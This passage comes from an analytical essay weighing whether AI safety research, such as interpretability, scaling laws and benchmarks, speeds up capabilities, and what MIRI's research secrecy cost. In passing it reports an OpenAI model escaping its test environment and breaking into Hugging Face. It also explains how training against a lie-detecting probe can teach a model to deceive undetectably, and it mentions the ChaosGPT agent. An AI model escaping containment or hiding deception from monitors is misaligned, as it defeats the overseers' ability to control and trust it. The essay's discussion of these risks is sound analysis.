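| One gate value per head | 1.6 million | 60.05 |
| A gate value for every number in a head's output | 201 million | 60.82 |

The gate also cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. But Qiu and colleagues, most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, had set out to learn what gates do, and found along the way that the attention sinks disappeared. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*.

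The research on attention sinks began outside AI safety. Xiao and colleagues worked at MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA, and their project started as a summer internship at Meta. Other researchers had noticed a similar attention pattern in an earlier language model in 2019. A rule that safety researchers should withhold interpretability results would not have affected this work. It could have covered Anthropic's work on induction heads, because people worried about AI risk founded the company and its interpretability team wanted to understand models.

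### Lucius's argument

Hobbhahn and Chan also published the opinion of a researcher named Lucius, who thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very bad. He thought people would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand in the programming language C, without any training, before they could align a model and detect deception. He expected anyone who understood models that well to find large improvements, because people had discovered current designs mostly by guesswork.

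Lucius apparently also wrote the comment about reactors and bombs, in which he expected the gains for alignment and capabilities to be roughly proportional. He added that aiming a powerful system at a chosen goal is probably harder than building one. If so, anyone who solves alignment will have learned most of what they need to build powerful AI.

If interpretability's effects on safety and capabilities grow in proportion, that is a good reason not to be reassured by its harmless record, but it isn't enough to justify secrecy. Suppose a modest result brings safety methods three weeks closer and dangerous systems one week closer. A result ten times as important would then bring safety methods 30 weeks closer and dangerous systems 10 weeks closer, so publishing it would be even better. To justify withholding, Lucius would need to show that the proportion is unfavourable, or that the capability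 gains come first, as Soares expected when he proposed a closed network.

One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that a new insight will help people improve models more than it helps people align them, because improving a model is easier and more people are trying to do it. Another replied that a problem may be easy because it has many solutions, in which case one more adds little, while a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable. This reply seems right about ideas that duplicate existing methods, but it doesn't cover a discovery that makes every model cheaper to train.

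The earlier objection that people seldom improve a network by accident led to an argument about the work of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post predicted that top engineers, if surveyed, would name several of his publications among the best reading for improving at their jobs. A sceptic offered an even-money bet that none would make the top ten, expecting the list to be full of advice on debugging and software libraries. The first commenter wanted odds of two to one, and no one ran the survey.

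Nine months after Anthropic published its research on induction heads, researchers at Stanford and Buffalo who were trying to improve performance used it to design a better architecture. Safety researchers may rarely improve models by accident, as sceptics argue, but publishing their results lets others use them to improve models deliberately.

The commenter who thought the proportion unfavourable suggested studying narrower subjects, such as a model's values, so that people would probably use the results only for alignment. The commenter's example was earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Someone objected that narrow research only helps with problems people already know about. This is a real drawback, since one reason to look inside a model is to find dangers nobody thought to test for.

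### Potts's assessment

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford responds to people who think interpretability has contributed nothing to AI's progress. He argues that analysis can lead to better models, and he counts this in the field's favor. He points out that in 2013 two researchers used a new method of analysis to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. He also says that induction heads led to better state space models, including H3, and that the discovery of "register tokens" led to better image models. Register tokens give an image model somewhere to store surplus information, much as attention sinks do in a language model.

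Potts also addressed the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple systems with more computing power eventually beat systems that people have carefully customised. Potts replied that analysis can make a system easier to scale. For example, researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found methods that helped models handle much longer texts.

Potts was much less positive about interpretability's contribution to safety. When GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts still hoped interpretability would make AI safer in the long run, but he had no successes to cite, and he advised the field to diversify away from safety.

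Better models with no clear gain in safety would be about the worst combination for someone who fears faster progress. But Potts counts any careful study of how networks behave as interpretability, including informal work by people trying to improve performance. Of the improvements he lists, only those from induction heads clearly began with safety researchers. His essay is therefore better evidence that understanding models can improve them than that safety researchers have improved them much.

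### Interpretability in training and on sale

Developers can also use interpretability during training. In 2023 Nanda thought that combining interpretability with RLHF would easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and that researchers should practise combining them. He also warned that such training might break the interpretability methods and make a model's failures more subtle.

Suppose a probe detects 90 of the 100 lies a model tells, and a developer trains the model until the probe detects none. The model may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to lie in ways the probe can't detect. The probe gives the same reading in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell which happened.

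A forum commenter described a more encouraging experiment, in which researchers trained a small addition to a language model together with a probe meant to detect made-up statements. The model reportedly became more cautious about what it claimed, although nothing else in the training rewarded caution. The commenter also complained that nobody had tried very hard to make probes robust. If companies can use such methods to make chatbots more reliable, they will have a commercial reason to adopt them, as they did with RLHF.

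Goodfire, a company that co-organised the meeting for which Potts wrote his essay, is building interpretability tools for the most advanced AI systems. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, discussed how such tools could help developers move beyond trial and error in a 2026 conversation with South Park Commons, a start-up community he once belonged to. The conversation was a response to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Goodfire presents its tools as a way to make models easier to control. McGrath has an obvious interest in the tools' success, and he was describing an aim rather than a measured result.

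Hobbhahn and Chan also list replacing trial and error as their third way to advance capabilities. An engineer who can see why a change failed needs fewer experiments to find one that works. A company can sell tools that show this without publishing how they work, so secrecy would keep the methods from independent safety researchers while developers who buy the tools still benefit.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought it might be better for capabilities to come from understanding than from size and guesswork, because the resulting models might be easier to interpret. But they expected other developers to quickly modify such models in ways that made them harder to understand. A commenter added that a powerful system built from well-understood parts may still be hard to understand as a whole.

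### How much spillover there has been

The clearest spillover from safety research is Anthropic's influence on H3 and Hyena, and it was small. If Hyena's 20 per cent saving had held for the largest models and every developer had adopted it, each could have trained a model that would otherwise have needed 1.25 times as much computing power. For developers quadrupling their computing power every year, that would have been a gain of about two months. The saving on very long texts would have been larger. But Poli and colleagues demonstrated these savings only on small models, and Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. The effect on the leading models may well have been close to nothing.

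This section covers only cases that researchers have made public. It may miss some, because an AI company can use interpretability research, its own or anyone else's, without telling outsiders. It may also overstate the influence of some papers, because researchers sometimes credit a well-known paper for an idea they would have had anyway.

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, apparently Chan, didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much. He said researchers had credited interpretability for improvements before, but none he knew of had lasted as models grew. He added that because so few improvements last, each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a very large effect.

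## Whether scaling laws and capability measurements should have been published

H3 and Hyena changed how models work, while a scaling law lets a developer predict how good a larger model will be and decide whether to pay for it. Tests of what models can do raise a similar problem, because publishing a result to warn the public may also encourage investors.

### The 2020 scaling-law paper

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly at OpenAI. They measured each model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. For a model with *N* parameters, trained on ample text until it stops improving, they found that the loss was about

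(8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶.

Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. The loss given by the formula corresponds to a perplexity of about 10 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and about 5 for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. The second figure is an extrapolation, because a model of that size is more than 100 times larger than any in the experiments.

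Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of data and computing power. They knew that none of these formulas could hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They expected the trend to break down at or before roughly a trillion parameters, but said this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

The paper also advised developers to use extra money mainly to train bigger models. It recommended that a developer with ten times as much computing power train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text, and stop well before the model finished improving. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since making it much wider and shallower changed the loss by only a few per cent.

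Four of the ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Amodei, who oversaw safety research at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with people, so that they could give it feedback. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives similar reasons for working with large models: some safety methods don't work on small ones, and the most serious dangers may appear only in very capable systems.

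The same document says that the scaling laws partly justified training GPT-3, which this team led. So the people who published the result were also among the first to spend heavily because of it. By 2023 Anthropic generally didn't publish research that made models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. That policy would probably have covered a paper on how to get the best model from a given amount of computing power.

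### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that the advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and modelled the loss as

*E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

where *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Training takes computing power roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so on a fixed budget a developer can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing power, a developer should increase each about 3.2 times.

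Part of the earlier error came from the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if the decline ends at about the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so they underestimated how well a model could do with a shorter run. Many of their models were also very small.

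DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing power as its earlier model Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher, so it took much less compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues made only this one comparison at large scale, but Chinchilla did better on nearly every test they tried.

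The correction is good evidence that the first paper influenced developers. Hoffmann and colleagues say the field trained increasingly large models because of it, and list GPT-3 and three other very large models, all trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also says the 2020 advice led to models such as GPT-3. The paper sped up AI by encouraging companies to spend more on large models, but it also led them to waste part of the money on models that were too big for their training text.

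The Chinchilla paper is arguably the clearer case of a publication that helped developers, since it showed all of them how to train a better model with the same compute. It came from ordinary research on efficiency, so a norm of withholding among safety researchers would not have stopped its publication.

### Whether others would have found the scaling laws

Someone else would probably have published the scaling laws soon anyway. Kaplan and colleagues cited papers from as early as 2001 that had found power laws relating performance to the amount of data. They also noted that another team had published similar predictions after Kaplan's team finished its own work. DeepMind had the staff and computers to run such experiments too.

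DeepMind's researchers started from the OpenAI paper and set out to check it, though, so Chinchilla isn't an independent rediscovery. Correcting the OpenAI result also took about two years, which suggests a valuable result can stay undiscovered for much longer than the six months some safety researchers assume, even when several rich companies would profit from it.

Withholding the scaling-law paper in January 2020 would have hidden its formula and supporting measurements, but not the basic strategy of scaling up language models. According to Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Geoffrey Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated, before the paper appeared, a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for this strategy. OpenAI had also publicly stated its hopes for scaling when it announced GPT-2.

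### A reason to invest or a warning

People who regret the publication of "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" in 2020 think it made a very large model look like a safer investment. Before then, a company that spent 100 times as much on training as anyone else had little idea what it would get. The paper suggested that returns would shrink predictably, with each tenfold increase in computing power cutting the loss by about 11 per cent, a figure that executives can use in budgeting.

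Others see the same predictability as a warning. In a written statement to US senators, Kaplan used the scaling laws to explain why AI systems were improving and would probably keep improving. Many of Anthropic's staff had also concluded from the laws that very rapid progress was likely. Without published measurements, outsiders who expected AI to become dangerous soon would have had to rely on claims from companies with an interest in exaggerating.

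I think the formula was more useful to investors than to anyone trying to prepare, because it predicts loss and not particular abilities.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. A legislator who read in 2020 that perplexity would fall from 10 to 5 couldn't have worked out whether the new model would write convincing propaganda or useful code, while an investor needed only to believe that it would be noticeably better.

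Some people who feared advanced AI tried not to spread the idea that scaling works. *Just Pivot to AI* explains that its author used to avoid any impressive AI project because it might convince more people of this. Now that "the secret is out", it says, such projects seem worthwhile, though probably not capabilities research at the top companies.

### GPT-3 and Gwern's essays

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Some safety researchers say it drew people into both safety and capabilities work. If so, safety could have grown more in proportion to its size, even if both fields gained the same number of people. Suppose 100 people worked on safety and 1,000 on capabilities, and the paper brought 50 more to each. Safety research would grow by 50% and capabilities research by 5%. But a paper that attracts researchers also attracts money for computers, and most of that money goes to capabilities.

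At first the paper persuaded few people. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that it met "no fanfare and much scoffing", and that the consensus was that OpenAI had wasted a huge sum on modest gains in test scores. Hao reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to outside developers that June, did impress researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta. DeepMind put more resources into large language models, but the leaders of Google and Meta didn't commit to them until ChatGPT appeared.

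Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued, against the sceptics, that neural networks gain new abilities as they are trained with more data and computing power, and that GPT-3 had not run into the diminishing returns to size that most people, including Branwen, had expected. The essay is the kind of attention hazard that Bostrom described, since it explained why facts that were already public mattered.

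Participants in the 2023 discussion of interpretability disagreed about how much such writing had sped up AI. One said that Gwern had substantially affected capabilities, though he didn't seem to be trying to advance them, judging by conversations with deep-learning researchers who called him an influence. A sceptic doubted that Gwern accounted for even 0.1 per cent of the variation in capabilities progress, and said that "substantial" means little if it applies to a thousand different effects. The first participant replied that almost no individual accounts for that much.

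Both could be right, because a writer can influence many researchers without changing how fast the whole field moves. The researchers' recollections are also weak evidence, because people remember the essay that persuaded them but can't easily tell whether seeing GPT-3 or talking to a colleague would have persuaded them a few months later.

In an older forum argument, participants disagreed about whether anyone besides OpenAI would have scaled up language models so soon. One cited Gwern's observation that the other organisations with enough money didn't believe in the idea, and concluded that without OpenAI much larger models might have been years away. Another replied that models were already growing and hardware was getting cheaper, so someone would have tried it. Executives at Google and Meta reacted slowly, which favours the first view, at least for the very largest models.

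### Christiano's case for sharing

In July 2023, six months after defending his work on RLHF, Paul Christiano argued more broadly in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that groups testing models for dangerous abilities should share their test tasks, their results and detailed descriptions of what models do well and badly. He wrote it at the request of one such group, ARC Evals, which he had helped to start. He thought these groups could even share small improvements to a system's design if these were hard to separate from the results.

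Christiano thought that ignorance of what AI can do is a large part of the danger. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful company might wrongly assume that its model can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments respond mainly to what systems can visibly do, so better information should bring better policy. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

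He expected the harm from faster progress to be smaller because the people advancing AI already know their models well, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Many developers were also already working as fast as their computers, money and trained staff allowed, so more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

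Part of this estimate depends on the claim, similar to one in his defence of RLHF, that speeding up AI today slows it down later. If companies make the easy improvements now, fewer will remain when investment rises. Christiano guessed that progress on language-model agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, would return half a day later for each day it took away now. He also thought a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. If each day lost now returns *g* days later, and a later day is worth *v* times as much, the net gain is

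*gv* − 1.

If a later day is worth two early ones (*v* = 2) and *g* = 0.5, the gain is zero, which fits Christiano's ambivalence about speeding up agents. He considered values of *g* from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. At *g* = 0.2, the trade is worthwhile only if a later day is worth more than five early ones. For Soares, *v* would be close to 1, so the trade would lose time at every value of *g* in Christiano's range.

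Christiano also thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent that writes out its plan in ordinary language and carries it out in small steps is easier to check than a huge network that produces only an answer. If better agents let developers reach the same ability with smaller models, the result might be safer. He still advised against speeding up agents on purpose.

### Objections to sharing

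Habryka disputed this last claim in the replies to Christiano's post. He expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks and to reward success rather than readable reasoning, which would make the agents hard to check. Christiano expected such training to make agents only slightly more capable. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and programming problems, which fits Habryka's prediction better, although many of these models still write out at least some of their reasoning.

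Habryka nevertheless thought that sharing information about capabilities was good on balance. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who accepts Christiano's argument about public understanding can support publishing test results without believing that agents are safe. That seems right, and it makes the case for publishing test results much stronger than the case for sharing improvements to agents.

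One objection was that if ARC Evals published a score for each model, companies might compete to have the most capable one. A commenter suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all models, which would tell governments what AI could do without ranking the companies. Someone involved in the work replied that the group had published how many agents completed each task, which also makes comparisons difficult. The group's August 2023 report also left out transcripts and details of its agents, so it shared less than Christiano wanted.

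Another commenter would first ask what people were going to do anyway. In 2023, for example, someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. Testing a similar agent under controlled conditions would be sensible, since users would soon try it regardless. Building a much better version that nobody else would have built is harder to defend. The commenter admitted that evaluators often can't tell which they are doing.

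Christiano's argument also assumes that the next jump in capabilities won't itself be catastrophic, because the half day regained later would be worthless after a catastrophe.

### Tests as targets

AI companies have promised to take stronger precautions when their models reach certain levels of ability, and they can keep those promises only if someone can measure those abilities. Open Philanthropy therefore requested proposals for better tests, warning that existing ones were not on track to meet this need.

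But a good test also helps developers. Engineers can try two versions of a model and keep the one that scores higher. If a computer can mark the answers, a company can also train a model on similar problems with reinforcement learning. An evaluator can publish the score, which gives the public most of the warning, and withhold the problems and marking software, which give developers most of the practical help. Outsiders then can't check whether the problems are any good.

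Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024, when leading models could solve fewer than 2 per cent of them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back to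 check the results independently.

The complaint was mostly about honesty and consent, but it also matters for spillover. A mathematician who feared faster progress might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, but had no chance to make that choice. OpenAI could also use the problems to decide which version of a model was better without breaking its promise not to train on them. But the benchmark also let outsiders check OpenAI's claim. The released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got a different result because it used more computing power or a different subset of problems.

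That same month, Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. Its eventual aim was to automate the whole economy. The founders argued that automation could create vast wealth and much higher standards of living, so they counted faster progress as a benefit. Habryka thought the announcement nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on the most advanced models.

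The founders' move doesn't prove that Epoch's publications sped up AI, since people can change employers even if their earlier work did no harm. But writing a hard task that a computer can mark takes much the same skill whether the task will test an agent or train one, so keeping FrontierMath's problems secret would not have stopped its creators from using that skill elsewhere.

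## What secrecy has cost

MIRI is the most useful case for judging secrecy because it kept most of its research internal for years and then reported the outcome of its main programme, which failed. Some people who worked there have also described what the secrecy was like, though their former colleagues remember parts of it differently.

### The outcome of MIRI's secret research

In 2018 Nate Soares described MIRI's secret research only in outline. MIRI had begun it in 2017, hoping to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections by which neural networks learn. The aim was to build AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares wrote that no one involved expected the research to end soon, and that the secrecy policy should speed it up significantly.

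In December 2019 MIRI still thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* announced that the work was being scaled back. MIRI kept supporting it in 2021 and 2022 at that reduced level, and in 2023 made policy and public communication its priorities.

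Soares didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause. But it could be part of what he called failures of implementation, since outsiders can't notice mistakes in work they haven't seen.

The programme's failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because research this ambitious usually fails anyway. Suppose the programme would have had a 10 per cent chance of success in the open, and that secrecy either made no difference or cut the chance to 5 per cent. The chance of failure was then 90 per cent if secrecy made no difference and 95 per cent if it did harm. Someone who had put the chance that secrecy did harm at 50 per cent should now raise it to about 51 per cent.

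It is just as hard to tell whether secrecy protected anyone. The programme may have produced little worth leaking, but ideas that failed to make AI safe might still have helped someone make it more powerful. MIRI's announcement contained no technical account that would let outsiders judge whether secrecy slowed the research, protected the world or did neither. MIRI's staff know what they withheld, but not what criticism they would have received for publishing it.

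MIRI did publish some research in those years, including Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework for thinking about agents. But comparing it with the secret work wouldn't isolate the effect of secrecy either, because the two dealt with different subjects. MIRI also warned that its public work was not representative of the rest.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, left before it announced its policy but saw the secret projects begin. She wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many of her colleagues worked on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran reasoning workshops and had close ties to MIRI.) She and other researchers were told not to even ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that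 it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people working on similar things.

Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI. She says people discouraged her because they thought AI would arrive sooner if rationalists discussed the subject seriously. Discouraging the post went well beyond withholding technical results, since a forecast doesn't explain how to build anything.

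Soares remembered the start of the secrecy differently. He recalled that various researchers wanted to do closed research and then argued at length about whether to hide the results, the direction of a project, or even the names of the people on it. He said he told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so that everyone could get back to work. Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She had complained about it and thought MIRI might then have changed it. Soares also said that he and Taylor had often misunderstood each other, and another commenter came to distrust her summaries of what people had said.

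In both accounts, researchers were unsure what they could tell one another, and an executive helped sort it out. This is a slow way to find collaborators. A team of 20 has 190 pairs of people who might be able to help each other, and the executive has to spot the useful pairs before they can talk.

Some commenters on Taylor's post thought this secrecy between colleagues was senseless, because people who understood the danger needed to talk freely if MIRI wanted them to get ahead of everyone else. Others replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell people only what they need to know for their work, because even trustworthy people sometimes reveal secrets by accident. One commenter added that if a group waits until it has a dangerous secret before introducing rules for keeping it, it may be too late.

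But the rule Taylor described seems to have protected very little. As one critic pointed out, it hid only who was working on a secret project, and knowing that would hardly help anyone build AI. MIRI could have let people say only that their project was secret, which would have kept the contents private without making ordinary questions awkward.

Taylor thought this atmosphere had also affected her mental health. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs, and was hospitalized. She had believed that her thoughts could destroy the world, which she suggested was unsurprising after people had encouraged her for more than a year to worry that a blog post might do so. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that she was blaming MIRI and CFAR for harm that came mainly from a separate group of their critics, who in his view encouraged paranoia and drug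 use. He said he didn't have hard evidence for all of this.

One person's memories, four years later, aren't enough to separate these causes. Taylor wrote that she wasn't sad to have chosen MIRI over a job at Google, and that she had done some of her best research at MIRI. Her account is better evidence of how secrecy can spread through an organisation, from results to project names to general conversation, than of how often secrecy makes people ill.

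### Avoiding work that might speed up AI

In October 2023 a LessWrong post with the sarcastic title *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* extended the complaint from MIRI to the whole alignment community. ("Timelines" are estimates of how soon powerful AI will arrive.) The author distinguished government limits on AI and agreements between companies from "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI avoid working on it or publishing what they find. They thought nearly all individual withdrawal did more harm than good, because it slowed AI only slightly while making safety research worse and cutting it off from the people who build AI.

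One of the post's examples comes from someone who had worked on a MIRI project. The team had feared that if it talked to other alignment researchers, Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread among them, reach OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. This person came to think that the team had been "overly cautious", had lacked the evidence to justify its fear, and should have shared more.

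Most of the post's other examples are advice. Soares had asked people to stop advancing capabilities, Convergence Analysis had suggested choosing safety topics with no application to capabilities, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had warned against even some work on applying language models. The post also mentions graduates who avoid a doctorate in AI and engineers who abandon an app, but as types of people rather than named individuals. The post is therefore good evidence that influential people recommended withdrawal, but much weaker evidence of how much useful work anyone gave up.

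The clearest case of someone holding back work came from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who criticized the post. He said he often decides not to publish an idea if it would be important to building powerful AI. He reasoned that if the idea is right, someone else will have to discover it before such AI can be built, and he can then discuss it freely. Until then, he may keep thinking about it in private. He called this a clear win, though he found such decisions stressful and expected never to know whether they were right.

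Whether Byrnes's approach makes sense depends on how much safety work has to build on the idea. Suppose other people would publish it in five years, and powerful AI would arrive a year after that. If he waits for them, other safety researchers have one year to build on the idea. If he publishes now, they have six years, minus however much sooner his paper causes powerful AI to arrive. Waiting is better if one researcher alone can do most of the safety work, or if publishing would bring powerful AI sooner by most of those five years.

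The post's author wanted people to stop thinking about timelines and ask only how to reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes objected that timelines are part of the risk, since some actions bring powerful AI much closer for very little benefit, and nobody will notice these actions unless they consider timelines. This seems right, but the author had a good point that fear makes people doubt a vague benefit, such as improving the reputation of safety research, while taking seriously an equally vague harm, such as a paper that might inspire somebody years later.

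Another commenter argued that it was safer to err toward caution, because unnecessary caution would slow capabilities even more than it slowed safety experiments. That could be true if everyone who builds AI became cautious. But if only safety researchers do, the headcount argument suggests that safety experiments would slow more, because there are too few safety researchers for withholding their work to slow capabilities much.

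### How secrecy slows research

Other researchers can waste time repeating a failure they haven't heard about. MIRI told outsiders that it had tried to find an alternative to gradient descent, but not which designs it had tested or where they went wrong. If ten people spend three years on a design and another group unknowingly repeats their work, the field loses 30 person-years. That is about a tenth of the technical safety research done in 2022, if the estimate of 300 full-time researchers for that year is right. Few other groups were likely to attempt anything like MIRI's programme, so secrecy probably led to less duplicated work there than it would in a crowded field such as interpretability.

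Secrecy also deprives researchers of criticism. The programmer Edward Kmett, who did most of his work for MIRI in the open, said that some of what he wanted to do didn't seem to work "behind closed doors" because he needed much more outside feedback than he could get there. A member of another MIRI project wanted it to become less private as it went on, because by then the team had specific ideas and could ask for comments on those without sharing everything else. Secrecy may therefore do little harm while researchers are still struggling to say what they mean, and more once they have a definite idea that others could correct, although a definite idea is also easier for a company to use.

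Sharing research only with trusted people is the usual compromise. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* favours the idea of one central organisation, open on the inside and closed to the outside, where the best researchers would gather. But it says MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this respect, and on Taylor's account MIRI wasn't fully open on the inside either.

A small trusted group can also run out of time. If 300 researchers each asked for advice on two results a year, and each request took one of ten trusted experts a day, every expert would spend 60 days a year giving this advice, about a quarter of their working time. One critic of secrecy expected such overload, and also doubted that the people trusted today will have most of the ideas the field needs. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he published some of his most famous papers. If physicists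 had shared their work only among professors at a few leading universities, he would have had little to build on.

Secrecy also creates a problem for newcomers, who learn from other people's work and get jobs by showing their own. One commenter defended Soares and Yudkowsky's right to mentor only people who accept confidentiality, since anyone who dislikes the terms can decline. That is fair to newcomers who decline, but those who accept may leave after two years with nothing to show another employer.

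MIRI expected secrecy to make recruitment harder, yet it recruited fairly well for a while. At the end of 2017 it planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, and two years later it had added eight, with a ninth due to start. MIRI was already well known and had money, so its experience is weak evidence of how a new group would fare.

Secrecy probably did more damage to MIRI's standing with academics. One commenter on the October 2023 post said that MIRI had started early in AI safety but no longer led the discussion, and partly blamed its lack of significant publications since the mid-2010s. Another thought MIRI had been reasonable to prioritise research over communication while the research looked promising. A MIRI employee later acknowledged that the organisation had communicated its research poorly, partly because it was deliberately keeping the work secret and partly because communicating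 is hard.

The loss of standing mattered more once MIRI changed its plans. In 2018 it was leaving persuasion to others, so a weak academic reputation seemed acceptable, but five years later it was trying to convince governments to halt the most advanced AI. Still, secrecy didn't stop politicians and the public from listening. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a US Senate forum on AI. Journalists ask MIRI questions that can be answered without new research, such as why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI, whereas a machine-learning professor deciding whether to take MIRI seriously is more likely to ask for papers.

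The October 2023 post argues more broadly that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio could draw attention to the danger because they had spent decades publishing AI research, and that people who avoid such research will never acquire that authority. A commenter replied that the two men are credible largely because they don't work for leading AI companies, and that discouraging new professors would take decades to have much effect. If powerful AI is only a few years away, the people discouraged from becoming professors would have come too late to help.

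### The case that privacy helps

Soares's main evidence that secrecy helps was that MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. MIRI's later experience during the pandemic is partly consistent with this. Many of its researchers moved to quieter, more rural places and lived and worked together in small groups. MIRI reported surprisingly large benefits, including faster feedback and more willingness to change direction, and the biggest change was its decision to move away from the secret programme.

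But several things changed at once, and MIRI gave much of the credit to the quiet and to having other researchers nearby. In Taylor's account, researchers in the same office avoided asking about one another's work. A group that keeps secrets from outsiders can therefore get the benefit Soares described, but lose much of it if colleagues also keep secrets from each other.

Defenders of small private groups also argue that a few people can found a field. Their favourite example is Claude Shannon, who worked out most of the central results of information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. Shannon recognised that the information in any message and the capacity of any channel can be measured, whether the channel carries speech or Morse code. One participant in a forum argument thought nobody else was close to this idea. Another thought Shannon was merely among the first to face the problem, and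 that somebody else would soon have solved it.

If nobody else was close, Shannon's case supports the claim that a small group can make a fundamental discovery without a large community, and it also means that such a group could keep its discovery secret for a long time. But Shannon published, and thousands of engineers then worked out how to use his results. Many people would likewise have to work out how to use an alignment theory before anyone could apply it to a real system. A commenter on the October 2023 post was also certain that a small group talking to nobody could never get every leading company to adopt its solution.

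### What evidence would settle the question

People who decide what to withhold rarely learn whether they were right. They may see companies using a harmful result they published, but they never see the work others would have built on a useful result they withheld. As one alignment researcher pointed out, a person can be very bad at these decisions for years without noticing. In 2025 a commenter on MIRI's fundraiser was still asking which of its past projects had failed and how they reflected on its competence.

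Independent rediscovery would provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose a secretive group found a result in 2019 and a university team published the same result in 2023. If companies then used it within months to train cheaper models, secrecy probably delayed that gain by up to four years. If only safety researchers used it, secrecy delayed their work by up to four years. If everyone ignored it, secrecy made little difference.

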